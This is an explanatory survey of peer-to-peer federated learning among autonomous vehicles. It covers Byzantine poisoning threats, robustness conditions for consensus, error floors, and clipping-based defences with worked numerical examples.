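# Security of peer-to-peer machine learning among autonomous vehicles

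## How vehicles learn from each other, and how one can mislead the rest

In peer-to-peer machine learning, also called decentralised federated learning, a group of machines train models together without a central computer. Each machine improves its own copy of a model on its own data, sends the result directly to nearby machines, and blends the models it receives into its copy. Autonomous vehicles (self-driving cars, drones, delivery robots) can use this to learn from each other without sharing their camera footage. For example, a car that has never driven in snow can benefit from one that has. But a vehicle that sends out a corrupted model also changes the models of the vehicles that accept it, and they pass the change on.

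Federated learning, the better-known relative of peer-to-peer learning, relies on a coordinating server. *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes three steps: vehicles train on their private data, they send updates (model parameters or gradients) to the server, and the server averages the updates and broadcasts the result. Most published work on vehicles uses this arrangement, and a paper with "decentralised" in its title may still use it. *Argos* (2025) presents a decentralised system for detecting traffic signs, but its vehicles exchange updates over links to infrastructure, not directly with each other.

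### Why a fleet might do without a server

The most obvious reason for vehicles to learn directly from each other is that they can't always reach a central server. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (Qayyum, Usama and colleagues, 2019) lists short-lived connections between vehicles and roadside equipment among the weaknesses of vehicle radio. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) argues that a server works well when participants stay put, but badly when links come and go and there may be no fixed infrastructure nearby. Two cars on a mountain road, for example, can have a good link to each other and none to a data centre.

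Peer-to-peer training can also reduce delay. *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) compared the traffic at the busiest machine in each design. A central server exchanges data with every machine in each round, while a peer exchanges data only with its neighbours, however large the network grows. On slow networks, the peer-to-peer version ran up to ten times faster than the centralized one. The traffic comparison also applies to vehicles, but the tenfold speedup is weak evidence about them because it was measured on clusters of up to 112 graphics processors, with no attackers.

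Peer-to-peer learning has only a limited privacy advantage over learning through a central server. Raw data stays on the vehicle under both designs, but *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (2025) points out that a malicious server can still extract sensitive information from updates. *How to Learn Collaboratively*, by Sharma, Zhao and colleagues, explains that this is possible because the server knows a participant's model before and after local training, and the difference reveals something about the training data. A peer can hide its starting model by keeping its averaging weights secret, but its neighbours still see the model after training, and the protection fails if they pool what they know.

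Finally, a server is a single point of failure for security as well as uptime. If an attack on the server succeeds, the server sends the infected model to every vehicle. Removing the server removes that risk, but each vehicle must then judge updates itself, using only information from its own neighbourhood.

Demir and colleagues offer some evidence that the exchange helps. In their peer-to-peer study, 100 vehicles used the VeReMi Extension dataset to learn to tell normal safety messages from malicious ones. When the vehicles trained alone, their accuracy averaged 0.68, where guessing would get about 0.5. With sharing, the average rose to 0.80, and the worst-performing vehicle improved from 0.47 to 0.70. Vehicles that spent their time in larger connected groups tended to do better.

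### What the vehicles learn

*Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) divides the software of an autonomous vehicle, whether it drives or flies, into three layers. The perception layer uses camera, radar and laser readings to identify objects such as pedestrians and stop signs. The planning layer decides where to go and how fast. The control layer turns the plan into steering, braking or rotor commands. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, usually with no human in between, so a mistake in an early layer carries through to the later ones.

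Fleets could share models for any of the three. *Hierarchical Multi-Task Federated Learning in VANETs* (2026) lists object detection, trajectory prediction, traffic-flow estimation and understanding whole driving scenes. Trajectory prediction means forecasting where other road users will go. It suits a fleet well because vehicles can get the correct answers for training by observing what happens over the next few seconds. In *Active Client Selection in Federated Trajectory Prediction with Uncertainty-Awareness and Heterogeneous Complexity* (2026), which uses a server, each training example consists of the paths that nearby vehicles and pedestrians have followed so far, the paths they then took, and a map. Traffic-flow estimates can inform route choice. For control, fleets could share learned policies, which are rules that map a situation to an action. The automotive privacy survey describes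 one that adjusts a car's speed to the cycle of the traffic lights ahead to cut emissions.

The layers of driving software, such as perception and planning, are becoming less distinct. EMMA, a driving model described in *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks*, takes camera images and navigation instructions and outputs detected objects, road elements and a planned trajectory together. Its developers trained it centrally. If a fleet shared a model like this, one bad update could affect both perception and planning.

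### One training round

The model on vehicle i is a list of parameters, x_i. A real neural network may have millions of parameters, but the arithmetic below is the same for each, so it is enough to follow one.

First comes a local gradient step. The vehicle draws a few examples from its own data, measures how wrong its model is on them, and computes the gradient g_i, which is the direction of change that would increase the error fastest. It then moves the opposite way:

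$$x_i' = x_i - \eta\, g_i$$

Here x_i is the model at the start of the round and x_i' is the model after the step. The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. With η = 0.05, a parameter of 1.0 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.9.

Next, vehicle i sends x_i' to the neighbours it has a link to and receives theirs. Then it averages:

$$x_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j'$$

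The x_i on the left is the model that vehicle i starts the next round with. The sum runs over every vehicle j, including i itself. W_ij is the weight that vehicle i gives to vehicle j's model, and it is zero where there is no link. Lian and colleagues say it encodes "how much node j can affect node i". *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) writes the round in the same order and puts three conditions on the weights: no weight is negative; the weights each vehicle gives add up to 1, which keeps the blend on the same scale as the models in it; and two honest vehicles give each other equal weight. Vehicles can work out such weights by communicating only with their neighbours.

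Lian and colleagues showed that the gradient step and the averaging can happen in either order without affecting their analysis of whether training converges. The averaging is an example of an aggregation rule, a formula that combines a vehicle's own model with the updates it receives, and most of the security problem lies in this step.

In an honest network, knowledge spreads from neighbour to neighbour over repeated rounds until all the models settle near a common one, as *Adaptive Graph Pruning with Sudden-Events Evaluation for Traffic Prediction* (2025) describes. According to Sharma and colleagues, the models need only stay reasonably close, not match exactly.

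### One bad value among four

Suppose four vehicles can all hear each other, and each gives every model, its own included, a weight of 1/4. Three are honest, and for some parameter they hold 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The fourth sends 10. The mean is

(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 10) / 4 = 3.25

which is nowhere near anything an honest vehicle believes. It gets worse, because the fourth vehicle can choose the outcome. To bring the mean to 2 it sends 5, and to bring it to 100 it sends 397. A plain average gives a single participant complete control over the result.

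The median, the middle value after sorting, limits how far one vehicle can shift the result. With four values, it is the midpoint of the middle two, here 1.0 and 1.1, so it is 1.05. Replacing the 10 with ten million doesn't change it, and whatever the fourth vehicle sends, the median stays between 0.95 and 1.05. But if the vehicle holding 0.9 also lied and sent 10, the middle two values would be 1.1 and 10, and the median would rise to 5.55.

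### How the value travels

A corrupted vehicle can affect vehicles it has no direct link to. In a simple example, a corrupted vehicle M and three honest ones, A, B and C, are linked in a line in that order. Every honest vehicle starts with the value 1, and M sends 10 every round. Each honest vehicle updates its value to a weighted average, with a weight of 1/3 on each neighbour's value and the rest on its own. C has only one neighbour, so its own value gets a weight of 2/3. The example leaves out the gradient steps for the moment.

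| After round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6.11 | 3.22 | 1.78 |

By round 3 the bad value has reached C through B, an honest vehicle that followed the procedure correctly. Sharma and colleagues give a general way to compute this influence using the mixing matrix W, which contains all the weights. After g rounds of averaging, each vehicle's influence on another is the corresponding entry of W^g. In this line of vehicles, the entry linking C to M is zero in W and W², and 1/27 in W³. M's value exceeds the honest one by 9, and 9 × 1/27 gives the 0.33 in the table.

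With averaging alone, all three honest vehicles would eventually drift to 10. Gradient steps counter this drift by pulling each model back toward its vehicle's own data, so the network settles somewhere in between. If A had used the median of its three values (10, 1 and 1), it would have stayed at 1, and the 10 would not have influenced B.

Demir and colleagues saw this spread in their safety-message network, where vehicles used averaging with no defence. When they reversed every training label on 25 vehicles, average accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.74, and with 70 vehicles it fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They report that the damage travelled over several hops, but the averages alone can't confirm this because they include the poisoned vehicles. The researchers chose to poison the vehicles that learned best on their own, and they concede that a real attacker might not know which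 those are.

### Who the attacker is, and what it can do

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker may do, made before anyone tests a defence. The technical literature on this subject mostly uses a severe one called "Byzantine". In the version used by He and colleagues, corrupted participants may send anything, including different things to different neighbours. They cooperate, and they know everyone else's data, models and algorithm. They cannot change an honest participant's state or tamper with a message between two honest participants.

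Misleading updates can come from several sources. Someone may have broken into a car's software, in which case the car has a valid identity and perhaps a long record of good behaviour. One attacker may invent many vehicles that don't exist, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. According to He and colleagues, false identities are a separate problem, for which truly decentralised remedies are difficult and sometimes need heavy infrastructure such as blockchains. A misaligned camera or failing position sensor can also produce bad updates without any attacker, and the VeReMi Extension dataset includes messages from faulty sensors as well as deliberate attacks. A rule that withstands arbitrary messages protects against faulty sensors too, though it may be stricter than they require, because faults don't adapt to the defence.

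He and colleagues observe that the risk to an honest vehicle depends on the total weight it gives to corrupted neighbours. Simply counting corrupted vehicles can therefore be misleading. In the line above, one vehicle in four is corrupted, but the total weight is 1/3 for A and zero for B and C. A single corrupted vehicle with strong links to all the others can do more harm than many corrupted vehicles at the edge of the network.

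*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ranks attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, and grey-box attackers fall between. Few real attackers know everything, and researchers who assume a white-box attacker usually do so to test how a system holds up in the worst case. White-box attackers include the adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is running and shapes updates to pass it.

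Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want to damage the models generally, so that they perform poorly at everything or never converge. Others want one chosen error, such as making every car in the fleet misread a particular sign, without affecting performance elsewhere. Bouhaddi and Adi, in *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, describe a tactic that serves either aim. Several corrupted peers send similar updates, so that each makes the others look trustworthy to a defence that rewards agreement. The paper describes the attacker's task as a balance between moving the victim's model as far as possible and staying hard to detect. Sending 10 when other values are near 1 moves the model a long way but is easy to detect.

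### Poisoned data, poisoned models and backdoors

Attacks on training differ in where the attacker intervenes. NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data, by inserting or altering examples. The simplest form swaps labels, such as labeling stop signs as speed-limit signs. A subtler form changes the images but leaves every label correct. In both cases, the vehicle trains normally on the bad data and sends the resulting update unaltered. The effect can be unpredictable. Demir and colleagues note that reversing the labels on a vehicle that had already learned badly may accidentally improve it.

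In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters and alters the update before sending it. This is the stronger position because the update doesn't have to come from training on any data. The 10 in the example is a case of model poisoning. NIST finds it most common in federated learning, where participants routinely send model updates, as peers also do.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a small sticker of a certain shape. An attacker can plant one through the training data or the update. The model still does well on ordinary test images, so checking its accuracy will not reveal the backdoor. To activate it, someone must later put the trigger in front of the camera. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs.

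All of these attacks corrupt the learning. An evasion attack, the kind that usually reaches the news, instead alters what a properly trained model sees. The standard example is black and white stickers on a stop sign that make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Researchers dispute how reliably this works on a moving car. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which such signs fooled a network only at certain distances and angles, but they respond that later attacks are less affected by changes of viewpoint.

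A doctored sign affects the cars that drive past it until someone cleans it, whereas a corrupted update affects every car that absorbs it, wherever that car goes, until someone repairs the model. The defences also differ, since better aggregation doesn't help a car that is looking at a doctored sign. But Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that a physical attack can act as poisoning if the system is still learning. This can happen in a fleet that keeps learning as it drives, when a car photographs the doctored sign and trains on the picture.

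However an attacker gets in, the consequence depends on which layer of the driving system fails. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues count it as a perception failure when a pedestrian's patterned shirt makes the detector miss them, because the person disappears from the car's picture of the road. They count a stop sign misread as a 45 mph limit as a planning failure, because the car still detects a sign and can follow the road but plans not to stop. Their examples are attacks on finished models. A poisoned detector could make either error without a sticker on the sign or a patterned shirt.

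### An honest vehicle can look like a liar

The same four values, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 10, could also come from four honest vehicles. Three drive in a dry city and the fourth on an icy pass, where the right value for this parameter really is 10. Each vehicle receives the same numbers as before, but now the mean of 3.25 is the correct average of what the fleet has learned, and the median of 1.05 discards the only information about ice.

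The central difficulty is that honest vehicles also differ from one another, because of place, weather, sensors and traffic. Researchers call this data heterogeneity. A defence that distrusts unusual updates will distrust the vehicle that the others could learn the most from. According to He and colleagues, the best attacks use the natural spread among honest updates as cover and build up a bias over time, so they are harder to detect when honest vehicles differ more. A central server would see every update, but a peer sees only those from a handful of neighbours and, as Bouhaddi and Adi stress, has no global reference to check them against.

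Filtering peers too strictly also causes harm. Sharma and colleagues describe how wrongly flagging honest peers reduces mixing, which lets the models drift apart and makes more honest peers look abnormal.

He and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove the problem entirely. In a road version of their argument, two large groups of cars, East and West, are joined by a single link, and one corrupted vehicle has a link to each group. Every car in East holds the value 0, for a dry road. In one case West is also dry, but the corrupted vehicle pretends to be a third group that reports ice, with value 1. In the other case West has ice, and the corrupted vehicle pretends to be a group that reports none. East receives the same messages in both cases, with one group at 0 and one at 1. The true average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so any single answer East settles on is wrong by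 at least 0.25 in one of them. The attack needs only one vehicle and two links, however many honest cars there are. Any guarantee therefore has to assume something about how well the honest vehicles are connected to each other.

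## Proofs about how many corrupted vehicles a network can tolerate

The simplest version of this problem leaves out learning. Each vehicle starts with a number, repeatedly exchanges numbers with its neighbours, and tries to finish with the same number as everyone else. Engineers call this consensus. A platoon (a line of vehicles that follow each other closely) could use consensus to agree on a speed. The averaging step of peer-to-peer learning does much the same for every parameter of a model.

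### Agreeing on one number

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a rule that needs only one setting, F, the number of corrupted neighbours to guard against. In each round, a vehicle looks at the received values that are higher than its own and drops the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the values lower than its own, dropping the F lowest. Then it averages the remaining values with its own.

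In the earlier example of four vehicles, the honest ones hold 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the corrupted one sends 10. With F = 1, the vehicle holding 1.0 drops the 10 and the 0.9 and moves to 1.05. The vehicle holding 0.9 drops the 10, has no lower value to drop, and moves to 1.0.

As long as no honest vehicle has more than F corrupted neighbours, every honest vehicle's value stays within the range of the honest starting values. A value above that range could survive the trimming only if F other values at least as high were removed first, which would require F + 1 corrupted neighbours. This holds for any pattern of links between vehicles.

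Getting all the vehicles to agree is harder. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight vehicles in two groups of four. Each vehicle is linked to the other three in its group and to two in the other group. One group starts with the value 0, the other starts with 1, and F = 2. Every vehicle discards the two values from the other group as extremes, so no vehicle ever changes its value, even though none is corrupted. The network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it requires removing five vehicles.

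The problem is that no vehicle hears from more vehicles outside its group than it ignores. LeBlanc and colleagues formalise this by calling a network r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of vehicles, at least one group contains a vehicle with r or more neighbours outside its own group. With F = 2, a network must be at least 3-robust, and the eight-vehicle network is not.

One well-informed vehicle is no help if it happens to be the corrupted one, so there is a stricter version. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups, either every vehicle in one of the groups has at least r neighbours outside it, or at least s vehicles across the two groups do. The exact conditions for agreement depend on what the corrupted vehicles can do:

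| Corrupted vehicles | Condition for agreement |
|---|---|
| At most F in the whole network, each sending the same value to all its neighbours | The network is (F+1, F+1)-robust (necessary and sufficient) |
| At most F near any honest vehicle, each sending the same value to all its neighbours | (2F+1)-robust is sufficient; (F+1)-robust is necessary |
| At most F, counted either way, free to send different values to different neighbours | The network of honest vehicles alone is (F+1)-robust (necessary and sufficient) |

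The first two rows suit radio broadcasts, which every neighbour hears alike. The last row is the "Byzantine" attacker.

These guarantees do not ensure that the agreed number is the average of the honest participants' values. In a simulation with 14 participants, LeBlanc and colleagues found that one corrupted participant could not push the others out of their starting range of 0 to 1, although it could with plain averaging. It could still lead them to any value inside that range by choosing that value and never changing it.

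Robustness is also hard to check. LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient method for arbitrary networks and could only test every pair of groups. There are about 2.4 million pairs for 14 vehicles and about 100 trillion for 30.

### A line of vehicles

Suppose a platoon has six vehicles, and each receives values only from the vehicles directly ahead and behind. The front three hold 0, the back three hold 1, and F = 1. The third vehicle receives a 0 and a 1, drops the 1, and stays at 0. The fourth drops the 0 and stays at 1. The platoon never agrees, even though no vehicle is corrupted. Setting F = 0 would fix that, but the rule would then be a plain average, and one corrupted vehicle could pull all the others to any value.

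The line isn't 2-robust, because no vehicle in the front or back half has two neighbours outside its own half. The platoon therefore can't tolerate even one corrupted vehicle with this rule. A better rule wouldn't help, because all the information the front half receives about the back half would pass through a corrupted vehicle in the middle.

Receiving messages from more distant vehicles helps a network tolerate corrupted ones. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that every vehicle in an (F+1, F+1)-robust network has at least 2F neighbours. The first and last vehicles have neighbours on one side only, so they must receive messages from at least 2F vehicles in that direction.

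They also prove that an (r, s)-robust network stays (r, s)-robust when a new vehicle joins with links to at least r + s − 1 existing ones. A platoon can therefore start with four vehicles that all hear each other, which form a (2, 2)-robust network. If more vehicles join at the back one at a time, each hearing the three ahead of it, the network stays (2, 2)-robust because 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. So a platoon of any length can tolerate one corrupted vehicle that broadcasts, provided each vehicle hears three ahead and three behind (or as many as there are).

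With a range of four in each direction, the same construction gives a 3-robust platoon. It can tolerate many corrupted vehicles, even ones that send different neighbours different messages, as long as no honest vehicle receives messages from more than one of them. This limits corrupted vehicles to about one in nine.

### From one number to a model

Two problems arise when vehicles exchange models instead of single numbers. The first is the number of parameters. The natural equivalent of staying in the honest range is for each blended model to stay within the region that the honest models span. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) cites a proof by Vaidya that repeated exchange can't achieve this with fewer than (d + 2)F + 1 vehicles, where d is the number of parameters and F is the number of corrupted vehicles. With a million parameters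 and one corrupted vehicle, the fleet would need more than a million vehicles. The second problem is that learning needs a result close to the honest average, which staying within the honest range doesn't guarantee.

Gaucher and colleagues therefore ask for less. They require only that an exchange leaves the honest models closer, on average, to the honest mean than they were before:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|x_i^{+} - \bar{x}_H\|^2 \le r\, \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|x_i - \bar{x}_H\|^2, \quad r < 1$$

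H is the set of honest vehicles, x_i and x_i⁺ are vehicle i's model before and after the exchange, and x̄_H is the mean of the honest vehicles' models before the exchange. An algorithm that can't do this is no better than not communicating.

Whether a network can tolerate corrupted vehicles depends on two quantities. The first, b, is the largest total weight that any honest vehicle gives to its corrupted neighbours. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of corrupted neighbours that any honest vehicle has.

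The second, μ₂, is the algebraic connectivity of the honest network, which measures how hard that network is to cut in two. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with each honest vehicle's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for each link between honest vehicles, and 0 elsewhere. μ₂ is zero if the honest network is in two pieces, small if only a few links join two halves, and equal to the number of honest vehicles if they are all linked to each other.

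Gaucher and colleagues prove that any guarantee stated in these terms needs

$$2b < \mu_2$$

If all vehicles hear each other, the breakdown point is reached when a third of them are corrupted. A practical rule that shrinks overly large differences works whenever 4b < μ₂, which in the same network means that fewer than a fifth are corrupted. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) traces the one-third limit to the 1982 Byzantine generals problem, in which no procedure can protect two loyal generals from one traitor.

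The proof resembles the East and West argument. *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024), the first version of the same paper, sketches it with three groups of equal size. Each vehicle hears every other vehicle in its own group and has b neighbours in each of the other two groups. Two groups, East and West, are honest, and the third is corrupted. Suppose East holds 0 and West holds 1, while the corrupted group sends −1 to East and 2 to West. East receives 1 from one group and −1 from the other and cannot tell which group is honest, so moving towards either value could take it further from the truth. West has the same problem with 0 and 2.

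In this network μ₂ is exactly 2b, whatever the size of the groups. With 100 vehicles in each group and b = 10, every honest vehicle has 109 honest neighbours and only 10 corrupted ones, yet no algorithm can guarantee an improvement. Such a guarantee depends on the number of honest links between the groups, so adding more honest neighbours within a group doesn't help.

For the same reason, a network may satisfy the condition when the corrupted vehicles are spread out but fail it when an attacker has chosen their positions in the network.

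Earlier guarantees were weaker. According to Gaucher and colleagues, a condition from Wu and colleagues tolerated a smaller share of corrupted vehicles as the fleet grew. With 100 honest vehicles that all communicate with each other, it allowed only about one corrupted vehicle in 90.

In a platoon, the condition for averaging models is much harder to meet than the condition for agreement. If each vehicle hears the three ahead and the three behind, at most six links join the front half to the back half, so μ₂ is at most 24 divided by the number of honest vehicles. With twelve or more honest vehicles, μ₂ is at most 2, and the condition fails as soon as one of them has a corrupted neighbour. Such a platoon can still agree on a speed, but the guarantee for averaging models no longer applies. This doesn't prove that training would fail. Gaucher and colleagues note that their limit comes from a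 worst-case network, and that another measure might allow more corruption in networks of a particular shape.

The researchers also tested the theory in a peer-to-peer network, using a task unrelated to vehicles. Two groups of 13 honest participants learned to classify handwritten digits, and each participant had eight links to the other group, so μ₂ was 16. As the researchers raised the number of corrupted neighbours from 1 to 11, the existing defences broke down in the order the theory predicts. But the digit experiments used a single random seed, so they illustrate the theory more than they strongly test it.

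### The error that remains

Even below the breakdown point, a fleet can learn the wrong model. Suppose ten vehicles all hear each other and know that one of them may be corrupted. For some parameter, nine report a gradient of 0 and one reports 9. If the vehicle reporting 9 is corrupted, the honest average is 0. But it may be an honest car on an icy pass, and the corrupted vehicle may be one of the other nine. Then the honest gradients are eight 0s and one 9, and their average is 1. The messages are identical in both cases, so whatever average the fleet settles on is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

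Researchers write ζ² (zeta squared) for the spread of the honest gradients, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. In the icy case it is (8 × 1² + 8²)/9 = 8. If δ is the share of corrupted vehicles, the same argument gives a general lower limit on the squared error:

$$\text{squared error} \ge \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1 - 2\delta)}$$

With δ = 0.1 and ζ² = 8, this is 0.25, the square of 0.5. For small δ it is roughly δζ²/4, which is why papers describe the error floor as "of order δζ²".

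Longer training can't reduce the error below this floor, because the vehicles can't tell whether the average honest gradient has reached zero, which is when training should stop. A bigger fleet with the same share of corrupted vehicles doesn't help either. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) credits the general lower bound to 2023 work by Allouah and colleagues on learning with a server. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) reports that peer-to-peer methods generally reach an error of the same order.

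Sharing only among cars that drive on similar roads in similar weather would reduce ζ² and so lower the floor, but a car that has never driven in snow would then learn nothing about it.

### What robustness costs in messages

In a sparse network the floor is higher, and vehicles must communicate more to lower it. For their practical rule, Gaucher and colleagues redefine δ as 4b/μ₂, where b is the corrupted weight and μ₂ measures the honest connectivity. They also use γ, the ratio of μ₂ to the largest eigenvalue of the same matrix. γ is 1 when all honest vehicles communicate directly with each other and close to 0 in a long, thin network.

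With one exchange per gradient step, the proven error floor is of order ζ²/(γ²(1−δ)²). With roughly 1/(γ(1−δ)) exchanges per step, it falls to δζ²/(γ(1−δ)). If δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, about 20 exchanges per step lower the floor from 400ζ² to 10ζ², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. These are upper limits on the error, so a real network may do better. However, each extra exchange gives the corrupted vehicles another chance to skew the average.

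If every vehicle exchanges models with every other, the number of messages is proportional to n² for n vehicles. El Mrini and colleagues reduce this number by having each participant request models from s randomly chosen others in each round, then combine them with its own using a robust aggregation rule. For a fixed share of corrupted participants, s only has to grow with the logarithm of n, so the total number of messages is on the order of n log n. Requesting models is safer than accepting whatever arrives, because a corrupted participant that could send models unprompted would send them to everyone in every round.

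Because participants are sampled at random, somebody will eventually draw a sample with many corrupted models, so s must be large enough to keep them in the minority even in the worst sample of the whole training run. In one experiment, 100 participants, 10 of them corrupted, learned to recognise handwritten digits with s set to 15. The researchers calculated that the worst sample over 200 rounds would contain 7 corrupted models out of 16, or 44%. Accuracy stayed very high under all three attacks tested. With more than 10 corrupted participants, the worst sample would have had a corrupted majority, and the method would have lost its protection. Each round took 1,500 requests, compared with 9,900 if every participant had contacted every other.

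On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 20 participants, 3 of them corrupted, reached close to 75% accuracy with s = 6. Accuracy was no higher when participants communicated with all 19 others. El Mrini and colleagues also simulated the sampling alone, without learning, for 100,000 participants, 10% of them corrupted. Thirty random requests per round were enough to keep an honest majority in every sample for 200 rounds. If the links were fixed and an attacker chose where to place the corrupted participants, each honest participant would need a neighbourhood of at least 20,001 to guarantee an honest majority.

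None of this peer-to-peer work involved vehicles. The method also assumes that any participant can reach any other equally easily, which is unrealistic for cars with short-range radios. El Mrini and colleagues accept that methods for fixed networks suit such cases better. Cars could avoid the problem by using a cellular network, but then they would depend on infrastructure again.

### Applying the proofs to moving vehicles

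Vehicles on the road constantly gain and lose neighbours, but this is manageable when they only need to agree on a single number. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the network doesn't have to be robust in every round, as long as there is a fixed limit on the wait between robust rounds. In a second simulation with the 14 participants, they deleted about half of the links at random in nine rounds out of ten, and the honest participants still agreed, but more slowly. However, the guarantee requires the whole network to be robust in some individual rounds, which may never happen in a fleet spread out along a motorway.

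*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Asynchronous Robust Networks* (LeBlanc and Koutsoukos, 2012) drops the requirement that all participants update at the same time, though it still assumes that a corrupted participant sends the same message to all its neighbours. *Resilient Synchronization in Robust Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, also by LeBlanc and Koutsoukos, studies agents that have their own dynamics, as moving vehicles do, and share information over links that change. The agents try to agree on a common trajectory rather than a constant, which is closer to coordinating motion.

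For learning, there is less theory about changing networks. Gaucher and colleagues assume that links stay fixed but allow for late messages. If a vehicle waits for every neighbour, a corrupted one can stall it by staying silent. Their method therefore lets a vehicle proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. This requires a stricter condition, 8b < μ₂ instead of 4b < μ₂. If all vehicles hear each other, the tolerable share of corrupted vehicles drops from under a fifth to under a ninth.

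El Mrini and colleagues prove a learning guarantee for links that change every round, but the changes have to be uniformly random. Changes in traffic are not, because a commuter's car meets many of the same cars every morning and an attacker can drive alongside its target.

A more basic problem is that a vehicle doesn't know how many of its neighbours are corrupted. Each of these rules needs an upper limit on that number. If the limit is too low, corrupted values get through, and if it is too high, honest vehicles discard each other's values, as the two groups of four did. LeBlanc and colleagues offer a version in which someone still has to choose the limit, but as a fraction f of the neighbours. The rule drops that fraction of the values from the top and the same fraction from the bottom, which suits a car that hears three others on a country road and thirty at a junction. It works if, for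 any two non-overlapping groups, some vehicle has more than a fraction 2f of its neighbours outside its own group.

Even a good estimate of the share of corrupted vehicles in a whole fleet can be badly wrong for the few vehicles that one car hears from. Suppose that 10% of a large fleet is corrupted and a car receives messages from five randomly chosen others in each round. The chance that three or more of the five are corrupted is about 0.9% in a given round, but about 58% for at least one round in 100. An attacker who positions vehicles deliberately can bring this about without relying on chance.

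None of these guarantees covers a car whose neighbours are mostly corrupted. That car would need evidence from outside the updates, such as trust measured from radio signals. Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether one part of a network can still learn reliably when another part exceeds the limit on corrupted neighbours.

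## Self-tuning defences that come with proofs

A vehicle can limit the harm from a bad update without identifying who is lying. With clipping, it measures how far each received model is from its own, reduces any distance above a threshold to that threshold, and then averages the models. A lying vehicle can still shift the average, but by no more than the threshold times the weight given to its model. The threshold is hard to choose because the best value changes from round to round and from vehicle to vehicle. Self-tuning defences use the available data and updates to set the threshold, or something that serves the same purpose.

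### Why a fixed threshold fails

Suppose a vehicle holds 1.0 for some parameter. Its honest neighbours send 0.9, 1.1 and 3.0, the last from a car that has driven in snow, and a corrupted neighbour sends 10. The four honest values, including the vehicle's own, have a mean of 1.5. The vehicle gives each of the five values a weight of 1/5.

| Threshold | Differences from 1.0 after clipping | New value |
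|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 1.25 | −0.1, 0.1, 1.25, 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.1, 0.1, 2.0, 3.0 | 2.0 |
| none | −0.1, 0.1, 2.0, 9.0 | 3.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the vehicle learns little from the snow car. With a threshold of 3, it learns all it can from the snow car, but the liar pulls it too far. A threshold of 1.25 gives exactly the honest mean, but only by luck, because the liar happened to pull the vehicle in the same direction as the snow car. If the liar had sent −10, the two clipped differences would have cancelled and the vehicle would have stayed at 1.0.

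The snow car needs a different threshold in the same round. Its best achievable result is 2.22, with a threshold between 2.0 and 2.1.

If the honest vehicles all hold 1.0 and the liar still sends 10, the best threshold is zero. With a threshold of 1.25, the liar moves every honest vehicle up by 0.25 in each round, and after 20 rounds they all hold 6.0. Gaucher and colleagues write in the first version of their paper that a constant threshold adds a constant bias at every exchange, so the models can drift without limit. Training usually passes through both situations, since honest models tend to differ more at the start than near the end.

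### A threshold no vehicle can compute

ClippedGossip, the method that He and colleagues proposed for peer-to-peer learning, replaces the averaging step with

$$x_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\bigl(x_i' + \mathrm{clip}(x_j' - x_i',\ \tau_i)\bigr)$$

As before, x_i' is vehicle i's model after its gradient step, and W_ij is the weight vehicle i gives to vehicle j. The clip function leaves a difference unchanged if its length is at most τ_i and otherwise scales it down to length τ_i. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all parameters, so one threshold covers the whole model. Clipping limits how far a neighbour can pull vehicle i's model without changing the direction of the pull.

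The guarantee covers one exchange. Let ρ² be the average squared distance of the honest models from their mean. With a suitable threshold, the average squared distance from that same mean afterwards is at most

$$\bigl(1 - \gamma + c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\bigr)^2 \rho^2$$

Here δ_max is the largest total weight that any honest vehicle gives to corrupted neighbours, c is a constant, and γ measures how quickly plain averaging would bring the honest vehicles into agreement. γ is 1 if one round is enough and close to 0 if agreement spreads slowly. With no corrupted neighbours, the bound is the usual one for plain averaging. If the honest vehicles already agree, ρ is zero and they stay in agreement, provided they set the threshold to zero.

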